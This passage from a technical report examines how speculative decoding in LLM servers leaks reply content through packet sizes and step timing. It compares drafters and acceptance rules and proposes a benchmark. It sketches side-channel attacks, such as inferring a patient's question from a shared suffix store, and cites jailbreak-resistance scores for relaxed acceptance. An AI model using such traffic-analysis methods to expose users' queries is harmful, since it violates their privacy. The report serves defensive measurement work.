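Long blocks would also make the topic more obvious. With drafts of three tokens, the same two acceptance rates would give 3.5 and 3.0 tokens per step, so the maths reply would take 85 steps and the chat reply 101. With blocks of 15, they take 33 and 60. A short draft limits every step to a few tokens, which hides most of the difference between easy and very easy text.

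Wu studies speed, but the analysis also shows when the limit on block length matters. A step can end because the target model rejects a token or because the block runs out. In the second case, the number of accepted tokens doesn't show how many more the target would have accepted. After Wu retrained the drafters to fill blocks of 24 tokens, only a few percent of steps reached the limit, so an observer could distinguish step lengths that had looked the same with the shorter block.

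Replies that get stuck would also stand out, because an observer would see a long series of nearly full packets. In Wu's experiments, some replies never ended, usually because the model kept repeating a phrase. The target model accepted nearly every block in these replies, so Wu had to exclude them. In one run, only 111 of 179 competition-maths replies ended properly.

A block drafter might leak about as much information as EAGLE. *Teaching Diffusion to Speculate Left-to-Right* (2026) tested both on Llama 3 8B Instruct, the model used in the remote vLLM attack. EAGLE-2 yielded 2.85 tokens per step and a block drafter 3.32, and the formula gives between 0.85 and 0.9 bits per token for both. The block drafter made generation 2.59 times faster, and EAGLE-2 made it 1.45 times faster. No one seems to have published a leakage test on a block drafter.

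### Suffix decoding

Suffix decoding copies its drafts from earlier text. *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models* (Valluri, Nguyen and Grover, 2026) describes it as accepting a copied token only if it is the target model's top choice. Under this rule, if the store of earlier text were fixed, the words of a reply would determine its decoding steps, as with REST.

However, a store that collects finished replies changes over time. A recording made in the morning may not match the same reply in the afternoon, because the server has since stored other text to copy from.

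An attacker could also exploit a shared server that drafts from stored answers. Suppose the attacker asks about mumps and the server stores its answer. If a patient then asks the same question and gets a similar answer, it will arrive in unusually long groups. The attacker would only need to notice larger packets than usual, and would not need a library of fingerprints. Nobody has published a test of this attack, and it would fail if each customer had a separate store or if many other people had recently asked the same question.

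Valluri and colleagues propose another source of drafts for models that reason before they answer. While the model is still reasoning, a copy of it drafts an answer from the unfinished reasoning, and the server checks that draft once the reasoning ends. This shortened the total time by up to 24.1%. If the server sent the accepted part in one packet, the packet's size would show how much of the answer the model had settled before it finished reasoning. An observer might use that to tell routine questions from difficult ones, but again nobody has tested this.

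### Draft lengths that change and looser acceptance

Some servers vary the draft length during generation. *OUTLETS* (2026) describes two such methods, DISCO and SpecDec++. SpecDec++ uses a small trained predictor to stop drafting when a rejection becomes too likely. Its steps still end where the text becomes hard to guess, so the token counts would probably leak about as much as they do with a fixed draft length.

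Step times would also leak information, as they would with BiLD. If a small model takes 12.5% as long as the target model to write a token, a step with two draft tokens lasts 1.25 target-model runs and a step with eight lasts two. Padding the packets would not hide this difference. The attack on BiLD used only packet sizes, so it did not measure this timing leak.

Other methods set the draft length according to the server's needs. According to *StreamServe* (2026), the AdaServe system chooses it for each request to meet a speed target, while StreamServe also considers the load on the server. Load has nothing to do with the text of one customer's reply, so adjusting for it would make recordings harder to match.

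Relaxed acceptance lets the server accept tokens that the exact rule would reject. The study of secure speculative decoding by Zhang and colleagues compares six such rules. LossySD and SpecCascade keep a random test, while BiLD, FSD, FLy and MARS use fixed comparisons. MARS, for example, accepts the target model's second choice if it scores nearly as high as the first.

Relaxed acceptance should reduce the information the trace can carry when the acceptance rate is already high. A rise in the rate from 0.8 to 0.95 would cut the trace's capacity from 0.63 to 0.23 bits per token. But even 0.23 bits per token is far more than an observer needs to pick one question out of 50, and an acceptance test that makes a fixed comparison adds no noise to the trace.

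Relaxing the acceptance rule would also be a poor privacy measure because it makes the model more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Zhang and colleagues scored jailbreak resistance on a scale where 0% matches the small model and 100% matches the target model. Across two pairs of models, the relaxed rules averaged 68% and 78%, compared with 91% and 102% for the exact rule. BiLD is the only one of the six with a published leakage test.

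### How to compare drafters fairly

*Unlocking Efficiency in Large Language Model Inference*, a 2024 survey, introduced Spec-Bench to compare the speed of speculative decoding methods, because earlier papers had tested them on different hardware and tasks. A leakage comparison also needs to keep hardware and tasks constant, and the drafters should work on identical replies.

Exact speculation makes this possible. It doesn't change the target model's probabilities, so researchers could generate the replies once and use them for every drafter:

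1. Choose a target model with several drafters, such as Qwen3 8B for the block drafters or Qwen3-Next for EAGLE-3 and multi-token prediction.
2. Generate many replies to each question with speculation switched off, at several temperatures.
3. Run every drafter over the same replies with the same maximum draft length, and record how many tokens each step would have yielded. Drafters that sample need several runs per reply.
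4. Train the same classifier on token counts alone, on token lengths alone and on both. It should tolerate shifted sequences, so that one extra word at the start doesn't spoil the match.
5. Report the accuracy next to the speed-up, because a drafter that rarely guesses correctly may leak little and also save little time.

The repeated runs in the third step would separate noise caused by the drafter's randomness from noise caused by the model's wording. If a sampling drafter's traces differ as much across repeated runs of one fixed reply as they do between two replies to the same question, the drafter's randomness matters more than the model's wording.

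The questions should include reworded and unrelated ones. The 880 prompts from Abramovich and colleagues would work for topics, since they cover 11 categories and the group's software already records the token counts.

The test also has to be larger. With 250 replies, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Reliably detecting a five-point difference between two drafters takes about 1,300 replies per drafter, or fewer if both are tested on the same replies.

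Relaxed acceptance rules change what the model writes, so they need to be tested on their own replies. Suffix decoding needs two versions of the test, one with a fixed store and one with a store that fills up as other people's requests arrive. The drafters that differ most should then be tested again on a live server with real traffic, because the vLLM attack used a simulated load that did not affect packet sizes.
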